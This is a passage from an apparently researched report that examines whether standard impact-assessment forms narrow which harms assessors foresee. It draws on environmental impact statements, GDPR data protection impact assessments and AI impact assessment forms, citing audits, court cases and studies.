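The Act gave agencies little help in deciding what to look for. *A Procedure for Evaluating Environmental Impact* (Leopold, Clarke and colleagues, 1971) provided a ready-made table, now known as the Leopold matrix. Its columns are 100 actions, such as blasting and trucking, and its rows are 88 characteristics of the environment, such as soils, fish and employment. Each of the 8,800 boxes stands for the effect of one action on one characteristic. The assessor puts a slash through the boxes that matter, then scores the most important ones from 1 to 10 for magnitude and again for importance. In early trials, a typical project needed only 25 to 50 boxes.

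Each axis is a checklist, but crossing them produces combinations that nobody had to think of in advance, much as guide words do in HAZOP. One box, for example, combines "railroads" with "land animals". Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel, also in the Environment Canada volume, describe a study that could have used the matrix. In 1853 the US government sent out parties to survey routes for a railway to the Pacific. Their reports compared the routes on criteria such as gradient, snow depth, fuel and cost, and contained much natural history. They didn't mention that the railway might nearly wipe out the continent's most important wild animal, presumably the bison. Someone using the matrix would at least have had to see that box before skipping it. The comparison makes the matrix look better than it should, though, since its designers knew what had happened to the bison.

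Leopold and colleagues warned that even this large matrix might not contain everything a project needed. Ponce's *The Leopold Matrix* gives the full list, in which both axes end with blank lines for "others". But Leopold and colleagues also encouraged a shorter list by telling assessors to concentrate on first-order effects and not to dilute the text with "obviously trivial side issues". This advice is a reasonable way to keep a document readable, but it also lets the assessor drop an effect before anyone else can question the choice.

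The matrix's worked example is a proposed phosphate mine in a California forest. It uses a reduced matrix of nine actions and 13 characteristics. The highest importance score, 10, went to the effects of blasting, trucking and sulphur fumes on the California condor, a rare bird. The example includes trucking the phosphate to market but leaves out what buyers would do with it. Much of the world's phosphate becomes fertiliser, which can wash into lakes and feed algae. The full matrix has entries for both fertiliser use and this kind of pollution, so it had a place for this effect.

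The people who left it out had written the list themselves. They probably assumed that the project ended at the highway, much as the task diagram for the warfarin clinic covered only the service itself. The example was only a demonstration, so it would be unfair to call the omission a mistake, but it suggests that where an assessor draws a project's boundary can matter more than the number of headings.

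### Counting impacts that nobody predicted

Audits of environmental impact statements usually check the predictions one by one, so they can't find impacts that the statements never predicted. Even these audits are rare. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports only a handful of studies that have tried to verify predictions.

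Two Australian audits illustrate the limits of using audits to find omitted impacts. *Environmental auditing* examined artificial waterways in Western Australia to check whether developers had met their conditions, whether predictions were accurate and whether the procedure worked. None of these checks is specifically a search for missing impacts. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments* reports second-hand that Buckley's 1991 national audit found predictions to be less than 50% accurate, but that figure doesn't measure how many impacts went unpredicted.

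Two other audits did count unpredicted impacts. Culhane's team drew 150 American statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 for fieldwork. They covered dams, roads, nuclear plants, housing and public land, and contained 1,105 forecasts. The team examined 239 impacts and held 120 interviews with people who knew the projects, partly to find significant impacts that the writers had failed to anticipate. Culhane classified the 239 impacts like this:

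| Forecast compared with outcome | Impacts |
|---|---|
| Close match | 65 |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 |
| Impact smaller than forecast | 25 |
| Some impact forecast, none clearly visible | 18 |
| Inconsistent with the forecast | 15 |
| Impact larger than forecast | 10 |
| Badly understated | 5 |
| Not anticipated | 3 |
| Other | 34 |

Two of the three unanticipated impacts were minor and beneficial. The harmful one was in Tacoma Harbour, where dredging stirred up toxic material. Four of the five badly understated impacts were also harmful.

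Wood, Dipper and Jones followed up 28 projects in Britain for *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), using site visits, interviews and documents. They found 865 predictions but could check only 488, mostly because data were missing or the wording was vague. Of those, 79% were accurate or nearly so. They found only six impacts that had not been predicted.

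These counts shouldn't be compared with the number of predictions checked. Culhane's three omissions, for instance, came from asking about whole projects, while the 239 impacts included only a sample of the forecasts. A fairer summary is nine unpredicted impacts in 57 projects, or about one for every six projects. If that rate is about right, it limits how much templates can have narrowed the assessments, because they can't have caused more omissions than there were.

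The true number of unpredicted impacts is probably higher. The problem at Tacoma emerged only because later studies found that the harbour's sediments were toxic, and nobody does such studies everywhere. Culhane's team couldn't find adequate information on 29% of the impacts it looked up, even though the agencies had predicted them. Records of unpredicted impacts are presumably worse. People who know a project well may also share its planners' idea of what it affects, and site visits are more likely to reveal impacts that are local and appear quickly.

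Vague wording also hides omissions, because an auditor can hardly call an impact missing if the forecast covers almost everything. The statement for a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, said that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils. As Culhane points out, this would have been true whether enrolment at the nearest school fell or doubled. A few forecasts mentioned only "environmental impacts", without naming any.

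In another case, assessors thought of the right harm and dismissed it. A housing estate in Virginia stood near a firing range, and the impact statement said there was "no possibility" of projectiles overshooting the range. In April 1983, military police shooting there hit several houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets. Public safety was already on the list, so another heading wouldn't have helped. The assessors underestimated the risk, as in Britain's scenario of 200 deaths from an emerging disease.

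Neither audit had a comparison group, so neither tests for narrowing directly. But Culhane's count of impact types is mildly reassuring. The 29 statements mentioned 188 types, some only once or twice, including age discrimination. Age discrimination isn't on the Leopold matrix, so at least some writers looked beyond the standard environmental headings.

### Categories that entered late

Cumulative effects, health and climate received less attention in the early 1970s than they have in recent decades, but the matrix of 1971 already had rows for "climate (micro, macro)" and "health and safety".

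In the mine example, Leopold and colleagues left the climate row out of the reduced table, although the diesel equipment would produce exhaust gases. Few people in 1971 would have connected a mine's exhaust with the world's climate, and seeing the word "climate" evidently didn't prompt the idea. Under health and safety, they mainly considered extra trucks on the highway. They counted the sulphur fumes against air quality and condors instead. That choice may have been reasonable, since only six people lived within five miles year-round, but it shows that a broad heading leaves assessors to decide which harms to consider under it.

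Cumulative effects fit the form less well. The matrix sets a single project's actions against the environment, so it has no column for a neighboring mine. An assessor could think of two mines polluting the same stream and still have no obvious box in which to record their combined effect. Vallance raised a similar problem about interconnected emergencies.

Courts and regulators strengthened the requirement to consider cumulative effects. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider pending proposals together when their combined impact would fall on the same region. The Council's 1978 regulations went further and required agencies to consider other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. The Council dropped that requirement in 2020 and restored it in 2022. Assessors knew about cumulative effects throughout, so these last two changes can't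 reflect what they were able to imagine.

Lawsuits also brought climate into some assessments. In 2007, after several states and environmental groups sued, a federal appeals court found fault with the environmental assessment for new fuel economy standards. Here too, the assessors had thought of the effect. They had estimated the carbon dioxide emissions but hadn't properly assessed what those emissions would add to climate change.

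Court cases leave better records than other ways of expanding the list of impacts that statements cover. When an assessor quietly adds a topic, no dated court ruling records the change, so the history probably gives judges and plaintiffs too much credit for the expansion.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing more than four million barrels of oil from the well. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) then became notorious. Although it was not an environmental impact statement, it too had a heading for what oil might harm. Under "sensitive biological resources", it listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals, none of which live near the Gulf, as the Associated Press noted in a story reproduced in SEJ's *AP IMPACT*. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died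 in 2005.

In *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility found a more serious fault in the plan. It contained nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well. The federal government had approved the plan anyway.

The walruses and the missing blowout need separate explanations. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill*, BP had copied from an earlier plan intended for the Arctic. If so, the list of animals was written for a different sea and isn't evidence of what BP's staff would have imagined, because apparently nobody asked them to imagine anything. The heading wasn't too narrow either, since any Gulf biologist could have listed turtles and pelicans under it. Standard headings make copying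 easier because old text fits under them, but someone in a hurry can also copy a document without headings.

The industry had certainly thought of blowouts, since drilling rigs carry a device called a blowout preventer. The spill forms at the front of BP's plan even have spaces for the discharge rate and for whether a release is continuous. So a simple failure of imagination can't explain the missing blowout either. People seem not to have taken seriously the possibility that the preventer would fail to stop a blowout under 5,000 feet of water, and that the result would be the largest oil spill in US history. Residents of flood plains made a similar mistake about floods.

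The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011, concluded that government and industry had both "failed to anticipate and prevent this catastrophe". It found that the business culture had "succumbed to a false sense of security" because there had been no major crisis for some time and profits were remarkable. As with the Nimrod, such complacency could have produced a poor document whatever form the assessors used. The offshore regulator, BOEM, devoted a whole document to very large spills only after the disaster had made the need obvious. Its *Gulf of Mexico Catastrophic Spill Event Analysis* (2021) considers shallow and deep water separately.

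### Effects that the law lets agencies leave out

Suppose the library's insurer tells staff to assess only accidents on library premises. They'll leave out the risk that someone borrows an angle grinder and uses it to steal a bicycle, even if that was the first risk they thought of. Somebody has to change the insurer's rule to get that risk included, because a better prompt won't override the rule.

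On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court decided a case about a limit of this kind, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. An appeals court overturned the approval, ruling that the Board hadn't sufficiently considered how the railway would increase oil drilling in the basin and refining on the coasts of Louisiana and Texas.

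The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with three justices agreeing only with the result. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that NEPA doesn't require the Board to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement covers. Justice Kavanaugh calls the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in the opinion, which Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reproduces at length.

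The Board almost certainly thought of the drilling, since the railway was meant to carry oil. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the appeals court wanted "greater detail" on these effects, which suggests that the Board hadn't ignored them altogether. A checklist that included the words "upstream" and "downstream" would not have affected the legal question.

Such a limit is reasonable in that the Board decides whether to approve railways, while the agencies that approve oil wells and refineries can assess the effects of those. But this argument works only if one of the agencies also assesses the combined effects. Otherwise, they may assess each project carefully and still leave the combined effects out.

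The threat of lawsuits had previously lengthened statements. The Court described agencies that feared litigation as writing "ever longer" documents, and the 3,600 pages on the railway fit that description. A statement's length is a poor guide to the range of effects it covers, because an agency can add hundreds of pages on the same effects without considering any others.

The Council repealed its regulations in the same year. They had applied to all federal agencies since 1978 and rested on an order by President Carter. After President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, the Council concluded that it might lack the authority to bind other agencies. The repeal took effect on 11 April 2025, and the Council made it final, without changes, on 8 January 2026. In the White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026), the Council presents the repeal as a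 reform of the permit system.

NEPA remains in force, so agencies must still write statements for projects with significant effects. The law firm Pillsbury says each agency's own procedures are now the main framework. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have Substantial Discretion*, it is unclear how far an agency may still choose to include upstream and downstream effects.

Legal limits on what agencies must consider may eventually narrow which effects their staff think of. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) records that in September 2025 the Council issued non-binding guidance and a template for agencies' procedures. The Council told agencies that they need to consider only the "proposed action at hand". An official who has argued about downstream refining for years will know what the new procedure leaves out,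 but someone who joins in 2030 and learns the job from that procedure may never think to ask about such effects. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by having new and long-serving staff list a project's effects before they see any form.

If the repeal leads agencies to adopt different procedures, researchers could run another test by comparing the impacts each agency identifies for similar projects. The differences may be small, since every agency works under the same Supreme Court decision and many may start from the Council's template.

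### Does public comment correct the list?

Defenders of the process can reply that an agency's first list can still change, because other agencies and the public can name missing impacts during scoping or after the draft appears. Many of them have never seen the agency's checklist, and some know the area far better than the agency's staff. Culhane criticized the forecasts but still thought the process had exposed federal decisions to some thorough outside scrutiny.

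The most direct evidence comes from one of the five badly understated impacts in Culhane's audit. The Environmental Protection Agency had commented that the impact would occur. The Army Corps of Engineers, which wrote the statement, flatly denied it, and the Environmental Protection Agency was right. The comment process had allowed an outside agency to identify the harm and tell the Corps about it, but the Corps still controlled the final text.

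Culhane ranked the accuracy of forecasts on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.80 for all impacts but only 2.29 for controversial ones. Perhaps people outside the agencies could tell which forecasts were weak, or they may have argued most about the impacts that were hardest to predict. Either way, the controversy hadn't made these forecasts as accurate as the rest.

Successful comments are much harder to detect in an audit. Culhane's team worked from final statements, so they would have counted an impact added in response to a comment on the draft as one the agency predicted. Commenters may therefore be partly responsible for the low number of unanticipated impacts. Comparing draft and final statements for the same projects would show how often this happens, and it would be inexpensive because both documents are public.

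The timing of public comment probably matters as well. Leopold and colleagues proposed a procedure in which the agency could add a discussion of other people's objections at the end of the review. By then commenters have read the agency's list, and the experiments on supplied lists suggest that some will argue about its contents instead of looking for impacts it omits. Asking for their concerns during scoping, before they see a draft, should reduce this problem.

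A large number of comments may contain few distinct ideas. The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,000 submissions on the repeal of its regulations. Roughly 90,000 were form letters from organised campaigns, and only about 457 were unique. None changed the Council's conclusion. Those comments concerned a legal rule, so they can't show whether the public notices missing impacts. But an agency that reports thousands of comments on a draft impact statement may also have received only a few distinct points.

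Public comment also can't remove a legal limit on what a statement has to cover. The railway's opponents named the drilling and the refining, and an appeals court agreed with them, but the Board still didn't have to assess either.

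## Do data protection impact assessments steer assessors toward security and compliance?

European law requires organisations to consider how their use of personal data could affect people's rights and freedoms. Some of the main forms for this task devote more space to data breaches and legal duties than to these effects. Reviews of practice report a similar focus among assessors, some of whom confuse privacy with security or look mainly at risks to their own employer. It's less clear that the forms cause this, because data protection officers and IT specialists do much of the assessing and might write the same things on a blank page.

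### What Article 35 asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create "a high risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, has drafted a common form for these assessments. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) repeats the three kinds of processing that the Regulation singles out:

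- automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place.

The rights at stake in a data protection impact assessment go beyond data protection, as Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*. In principle, an assessor should consider whether a system could lead to discrimination or make people afraid to speak freely, even if the data never leak.

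The Regulation also gives organisations a reason to score risks low. If an assessment shows a high risk that no measure sufficiently reduces, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult its regulator before going ahead. This consultation can delay a launch, so a project leader with a deadline will be tempted to rate the risk as medium.

### Three feared events

National regulators have published their own methods. Iwaya and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and found that the UK regulator's framework came up most often, in 17 studies, followed by the French regulator's. The UK template leaves the risk table almost blank. Assessors describe each source of risk and its potential impact on individuals, and add compliance and corporate risks where necessary.

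The French method builds its risk section around three "feared events" instead. For the library's record of who has borrowed which tool, the events might look like this:

- Illegitimate access: a burglar copies the addresses of people who own no tools and are often out.
- Unwanted change: a clerk's error makes it look as if the wrong person kept a drill.
- Disappearance: a disk fails, and a borrower can't prove that they returned a saw.

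The French method organizes the assessment around events that are failures of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the traditional goals of information security. For each event, the assessor describes the possible impacts, the threats and their sources, then scores severity and likelihood. The impacts can be as broad as those the law covers, and the method mentions human rights and civil liberties. But the assessor identifies impacts by starting from an event, so a harm that involves no leak, error or loss has no row of its own.

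Iwaya and colleagues cite a study in which assessors overlooked risks outside an organisation's normal processing, such as access by law enforcement. For example, police investigating a series of bicycle thefts might ask a library that lends tools for the name of everyone who borrowed an angle grinder. Several innocent people would then become suspects, even though the access was lawful and the record was accurate and available.

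### A map that worked as intended

A fitness company offers a sharper test. Its app records where users run and cycle. The company combines millions of routes, removes the names and publishes a map on which popular paths glow brightly. In a desert where almost nobody else uses the app, the map shows a bright loop, which is where soldiers jog around the edge of their base. (Something very like this happened with the fitness app Strava, whose map attracted attention for this reason in January 2018.)

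On the French form, the risk section might go as follows:

| Feared event | The company's likely answer | Does the base appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate access | Strong passwords and encryption protect individual routes | Only if somebody counts a hostile reader of a public map |
| Unwanted change | The routes are accurate | No, and accuracy makes the harm worse |
| Disappearance | The company keeps back-ups | No |

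The first row, "illegitimate access", comes closest. An assessor who asks who might misuse the routes could think of an enemy army, then realise that the army could get what it needs from the map without a break-in. But the phrase more naturally suggests hackers, and the obvious safeguards against hackers do nothing about a map that the company publishes itself.

The French form also has an earlier section on legal principles, which covers matters such as the purpose of the processing and what users have been told. This could prompt someone to ask whether users know that their routes are used to make a public map. But the company can answer that question by showing that it told users and let them opt out, and the base would still be visible.

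So the harm has no natural place among the three events, though employees with a blank sheet might never have thought of soldiers either.

Assessors could also miss the harm before they reached the feared events. None of the three kinds of processing that the Regulation singles out clearly covers the map. Regulators' wider criteria, such as large scale and combining datasets, fit it better, so the result of screening depends on which list the company uses. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), a study of how professionals do this work, describes two participants who identify risks by first asking whether the data are sensitive. A jogging route isn't in any of the Regulation's special categories, such as health, religion and genetic data, but putting many ordinary routes together creates the danger.

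The law's wording also limits which harms an assessment covers. Under Article 35, the need for an assessment depends on the risk to "natural persons", which means anybody, but the assessment itself must cover the risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the organisation processes. The risk tables in the EDPB's draft also use "data subjects". A soldier on the base who has never used the app is in as much danger as the joggers but isn't a data subject. Harms to groups and to society raise the same problem, because the form is about what will happen to the individuals in the database, and a better list of events wouldn't change that.

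### Lists designed for privacy

Security engineers often use a threat list called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Privacy researchers developed a counterpart, LINDDUN, which stands for linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance.

STRIDE lists repudiation as a threat because a borrower might falsely deny having taken a drill, whereas LINDDUN lists *non*-repudiation as a threat because people sometimes need to be able to deny what they did, such as reporting a crime anonymously. A security form can therefore leave out a privacy harm and also count its cause as a safeguard. The library's tamper-proof loan record would be rated well under STRIDE, even though it turns innocent borrowers into suspects.

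Like "illegitimate access", STRIDE's "information disclosure" doesn't describe the fitness map well, because the company disclosed the information on purpose. LINDDUN's "detecting" fits much better because it means working out that something exists without reading any protected data.

German researchers have made a similar change to the security goals themselves. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability and adds three privacy goals: unlinkability, transparency and intervenability. Intervenability roughly means that people can have the processing corrected or stopped. The unlinkability goal may at least prompt someone to ask what a reader could connect the bright loops to.

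Assessors can also identify risks by considering potential harms to data subjects, as 7 of 22 participants did in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*. For the fitness company, "How could this physically hurt somebody?" is probably a more useful question than any of the feared events, because it also covers cases where nothing has gone wrong with the data.

Practitioners have mixed feelings about using preset harm categories in privacy risk assessments. Wairimu, Iwaya and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding practitioner perspectives on using privacy harm categories for privacy risk assessment*, gave 17 practitioners a risk assessment exercise and interviewed them about five categories: physical, psychological, financial, reputational and societal harm. Some found the categories informative and educational, while others called them misleading or too broad. Participants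 also said that harms vary a lot with the context and the person affected. These opinions don't show whether the categories led anyone to find more or fewer harms.

An experiment reported in *Privy* (2025) comes closer to measuring the quality of people's assessments. Privy is a tool that helps people designing AI products imagine and reduce privacy risks. It has two versions, a template and one that adds a large language model. An evaluation with 24 AI practitioners and 13 privacy experts found that the tool helped people produce good assessments and that the language model made them better, so even a template designed to help people imagine risks left room for improvement. But the experiment compared two structured tools, so it can't show which risks the practitioners would have found without one.

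### Who fills in the form

In March 2025, Hansen and colleagues surveyed 29 people who had taken part in data protection impact assessments, mostly in large organisations. Ninety per cent said they relied on text templates. Just over half used a tool their own organisation had developed, while 17% used someone else's template unchanged. To identify risks, about two-thirds used an internal list, and similar shares used a risk framework or consulted colleagues.

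The teams were small, with only two to four people in 45% of cases. These are the approximate shares of teams that included each role:

| Role | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Data protection officer | Over 80% |
| IT expert | Over 80% |
| Specialist in the planned use | Over 80% |
| Project leader | About 60% |
| Legal adviser | About 60% |
| Representative of the people affected | 17% |
| Outside company that processes the data | 14% |

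A team like this would lean towards security and compliance even without a template. An IT expert thinks of breaches because preventing them is part of the job, and a lawyer thinks of the Regulation. Expertise helped the mechanics in the car experiment, but they were experts in the subject of the tree. The experts here know about systems and law, while the harms happen to people who are usually absent from the team. Someone who had served on a remote base might have quickly spotted the problem with the fitness map.

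Few respondents seemed to worry about missing risks. Asked for up to three main challenges, 79% named the complexity of the processing and 59% a lack of time, but only 17% chose identifying risks. More than half rated their results good or very good. They may be right, or they may have missed risks without noticing, like the people who read a pruned fault tree and didn't sense that anything was missing. Respondents also had to pick challenges from a list, and Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their preset answers may have led people to leave out less common practices, the same kind of omission that this report examines in risk templates.

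The sample is small. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so the participants probably take data protection more seriously than most, and practice elsewhere may be worse.

### What the reviews find, and what nobody can count

One way to test whether assessments lean towards security is to collect a few hundred and compare the shares of named risks that concern breaches, legal compliance, discrimination and dignity. This is hard because organisations keep most assessments private. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 7% published their results and 41% shared them with outsiders on request. Published assessments are also unlikely to be typical, since organisations have reason to withhold embarrassing ones.

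The review by Iwaya and colleagues therefore offers themes, not shares. It covers studies up to 2023, 28 of them qualitative and only four quantitative, and many of the qualitative ones say little about how they gathered or analysed their data. Several of the reported problems fit the suspicion about security and compliance:

- People confuse privacy with security and confidentiality, and so misjudge the effects on data subjects.
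- Organisations assess risks to themselves instead of risks to their customers.
- They give low priority to risks to their own employees.
- They complete an assessment as routine and then, in one study's phrase, "put [it] on a shelf".

The second problem matters most for Article 35. An organisation can name the right event, such as a leak of health records, but list only the fine and the bad publicity as consequences. The row then looks complete even though it omits harms to patients, such as losing a job.

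Two studies covered by the review suggest causes other than the form's categories. In a field study, van Puijenbroek and Hoepman interviewed Dutch data protection officers and found that people considered working out privacy risks a vague task that depended on the assessor's skill. Organisations rarely audited the results. People facing a vague task may well fall back on familiar topics, and a more specific form could help them. The study also found that requiring key people to sign off the report improved its quality.

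In their study of US government agencies, Bamberger and Mulligan linked outside mandates to ceremonial assessments, in which an agency adopts the procedure to appear legitimate while disturbing its priorities as little as possible. They also found few ways for the public or outside experts to take part. An agency that only wants the document will fill in a broad form in as little detail as a narrow one. The explanation for the Nimrod safety case is similar, but it concerns a single disaster, while Bamberger and Mulligan described a general pattern.

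Some assessors identify a harm but have trouble getting it into the final report. Iwaya and colleagues cite an account of clients who resisted recommendations and wanted the report to obscure its core issues so that critics would have less to use. Consultants depend on those clients for their income. Removing the template wouldn't solve this problem, and it might make it easier for clients to keep a harm out of the report, because readers wouldn't notice a missing section if none were required.

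The official assessment of Germany's Covid-19 contact-tracing app was published on 15 June 2020, shortly before the app, so outsiders could examine it. In *Analysis and constructive criticism of the official data protection impact assessment*, Rehak, Kühne and Bock (2025) conclude that this first version had very significant weaknesses. It only briefly considered the organisation that processes the data, which they see as the main attacker in data protection. It also didn't work out safeguards against risks from Google and Apple in enough detail.

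In security, the organisation is normally the target of attack, but in data protection it is also a possible source of harm, because it holds the data and can decide to use them differently. An assessor who thinks only about security, whether because of a form or training, is likely to treat the organisation as the party to protect and overlook the harm it could do. Rehak and colleagues add that the assessment later improved immensely. Public criticism may have contributed, but most assessments never receive any.

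A long list of risks doesn't guarantee a good assessment, because an assessor can list a risk without taking it seriously. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona's assessment rated 14 of its 17 risks low, and that the club still received a fine under Article 35.

### A common form for Europe

The EDPB adopted its draft template on 10 March 2026, published it on 14 April and accepted public comments until 9 June. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, the Board then began reviewing the comments and will adopt a final version. National regulators will either use that version as their only template or treat it as what the EDPB calls a "meta-template", which their own forms must be compatible with. Organisations may still use another format.

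The draft covers cases like the fitness map better than the three feared events do. Section 3.1 covers threats from the processing itself, which the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) describes as risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed" and everyone follows the rules. Section 4.1.a separately covers accidents, attacks and other abnormal events, with illegitimate access, undesired modification and disappearance as the minimum. Assessors can therefore record a harm like the one at the desert base under section 3.1, and the three security events no longer represent all risk.

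Assessors might not use that place, though. CEDPO, a confederation of data protection professionals' associations, warns in its *EDPB DPIA Consultation Response* that many users may not immediately understand the difference between the two sections. If they don't, they'll probably put breaches in both.

The layout also favours compliance. Before reaching section 3.1, assessors fill in 16 rows with printed headings on measures that support compliance, such as "Accuracy principle" and "Right of access and to data portability". The table in 3.1 is blank. The explainer suggests a few threats, including linking and identifying, but someone who opens only the form won't see them. The experiments on supplied lists give some reason to expect long answers where the form is specific and short ones where it isn't, especially from people who already complain about a lack of time. But a blank table leaves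 assessors free to enter any harm, and the compliance rows might remind somebody of one. Nobody has yet tested the draft for these effects.

Two smaller features of the template should help. One is a box for explaining what the assessment has left out and why. The fitness company would have to write that it hadn't considered people who don't use the app, and a reader could then object. The other is a note that a very severe harm may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. This guards against scores that multiply severity by likelihood, like the one that put an attack on a car's sensors near the bottom of the list.

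The Board argues in its explainer that a standard form with predefined fields prompts complete answers, reduces errors and saves time, and that every regulator will readily accept the result. d.pia.lab, a Brussels research group, welcomes the draft in *dpialab contributes to edpb public consultation on the dpia template and explainer* as a step towards more structured and consistent assessments. Many organisations now use forms they made themselves, so the template should be compared with those forms, some of which are surely worse. The explainer also allows organisations to analyse risks however they like and use the template only to record the main results, in which case it might limit what they write down without limiting what they think of.

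Many assessors will probably use the template as their method anyway, because a small team under time pressure has little reason to do a separate analysis and then copy it into the template. The content the Board calls a minimum could then become the whole assessment. Adding more detail might not help. Hansen and colleagues cite a literature review in which Georgiadis and Poels warn that a long list of ready-made privacy controls may be more of a risk than an aid.

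If companies used a common form, they would also be more likely to miss the same harms, as two engineering teams are when they share a worksheet. The variety of home-made forms does little good today, because companies almost never see each other's assessments. Regulators can demand the assessments, though, so they could compare those written before and after the common form is introduced, and count the harms that involve neither a breach nor a broken rule.

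The EU is preparing a separate questionnaire under the AI Act. It is for certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems and must assess the effects on fundamental rights under Article 27, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

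## Do AI impact assessment forms steer which harms people name?

AI impact assessment forms steer people towards the harms they mention. In one classroom study, only students whose form mentioned stereotyping named it as a top concern. It's much less clear whether these forms also make people overlook other harms, because few studies compare a form with a blank page. In the closest thing to a direct test, people could name about as many harms unaided after using a list of harm categories as they could before. People who had seen concrete examples could name more, but language models wrote many of those examples and may give everyone the same ones.

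### Three forms and a video chatbot

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tried out three real forms on 38 students in an AI ethics course. The students worked in teams of three or four and imagined that they worked for a company with a realistic video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a version that could play any character a user described, and the other half a version that interviewed job applicants. In each team, one student played a machine learning scientist, another a product manager, and the rest spoke for the users or applicants.

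Each team had a single 80-minute class to complete one form:

| Form | Students | Format | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 12 | Online, mostly closed questions | Asks about effects on children |
| Canadian government | 12 | Online, mostly closed questions, with a running score | Long sections on safeguards |
| Microsoft | 14 | Document, mostly tables to fill in | Mentions stereotyping; asks about each group of people affected |

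Before and after the exercise, each student named the three issues that the developers most needed to address. Each student also chose the most urgent of seven values, including fairness, safety and privacy.

Half of the students chose a different value the second time. Five users of the Microsoft form listed stereotyping among their three issues afterwards, and no users of the other forms did. Several users of the US form worried about how the general-purpose chatbot would affect children.

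Students also raised issues that nobody in the class had listed beforehand, including job losses and the need for an audit trail. Johnson and Heidari treat this as a benefit of the forms, but an issue that is new to the class can still be on the form. The students who wanted audit trails had used the Canadian form, which asks about them. A student who named job displacement after using the Microsoft form is a more likely example of a form helping someone find a harm it doesn't list, because that form leaves people to work out who would be affected and how.

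### Steering is easier to show than crowding out

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and sensibly call their numbers suggestive. By a rough calculation, if the forms made no difference, the chance that all five students who named stereotyping would be among the 14 with the Microsoft form is about 1 in 250. But teammates who have just discussed stereotyping are likely to all write it down. If the five came from only two of the class's ten to twelve teams, the chance rises to roughly one in ten. Steering is still the most likely explanation, because the Microsoft form mentions stereotyping and the result for children also supports this explanation.

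Changes in which value the students considered most urgent are harder to interpret because no group discussed the chatbot without a form. An hour's conversation alone could have changed as many answers.

Students could list only three issues, which is another reason the study can't show crowding out. Suppose a student wrote "deepfakes, privacy, bias" before the exercise and "stereotyping, privacy, bias" after it. The student may still have had deepfakes in mind but left them out to make room for stereotyping. The American survey on the country's most important problem had the same limitation. Researchers could test for crowding out in a class by allowing unlimited answers, including a group with no form, and counting the harms students name that appear on none of the forms.

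One complaint suggests that assessors can think of harms a form doesn't ask about. A student who used the Canadian form objected that no question had made the team think about accessibility, or about which groups the chatbot could harm disproportionately. The student had evidently thought of both anyway. The Canadian government has since added questions on accessibility. The same student was confused by the running score and wanted to see which answers would lower it. Showing this could help people understand the score, but it could also help them get the score they want.

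The forms worked less well for the general-purpose chatbot. Students said the possible harms depended on the industry that used it, but some questions allowed only one answer about its use. A team that picks "customer service" to get past such a question may never consider the harms the chatbot could cause in schools or hospitals.

### An open statement, then a checklist

The machine learning conference NeurIPS allows a before-and-after comparison on a much larger scale. In 2020 it required authors to describe the broader impact of their research, good and bad, in their own words. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the authors have discussed negative effects on society.

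*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the 2020 statements and found areas of impact that included bias, privacy, labour and the environment. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) found that privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common topics. Its longest example, from the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the GPT-3 paper's authors had worked mainly on ethical questions.

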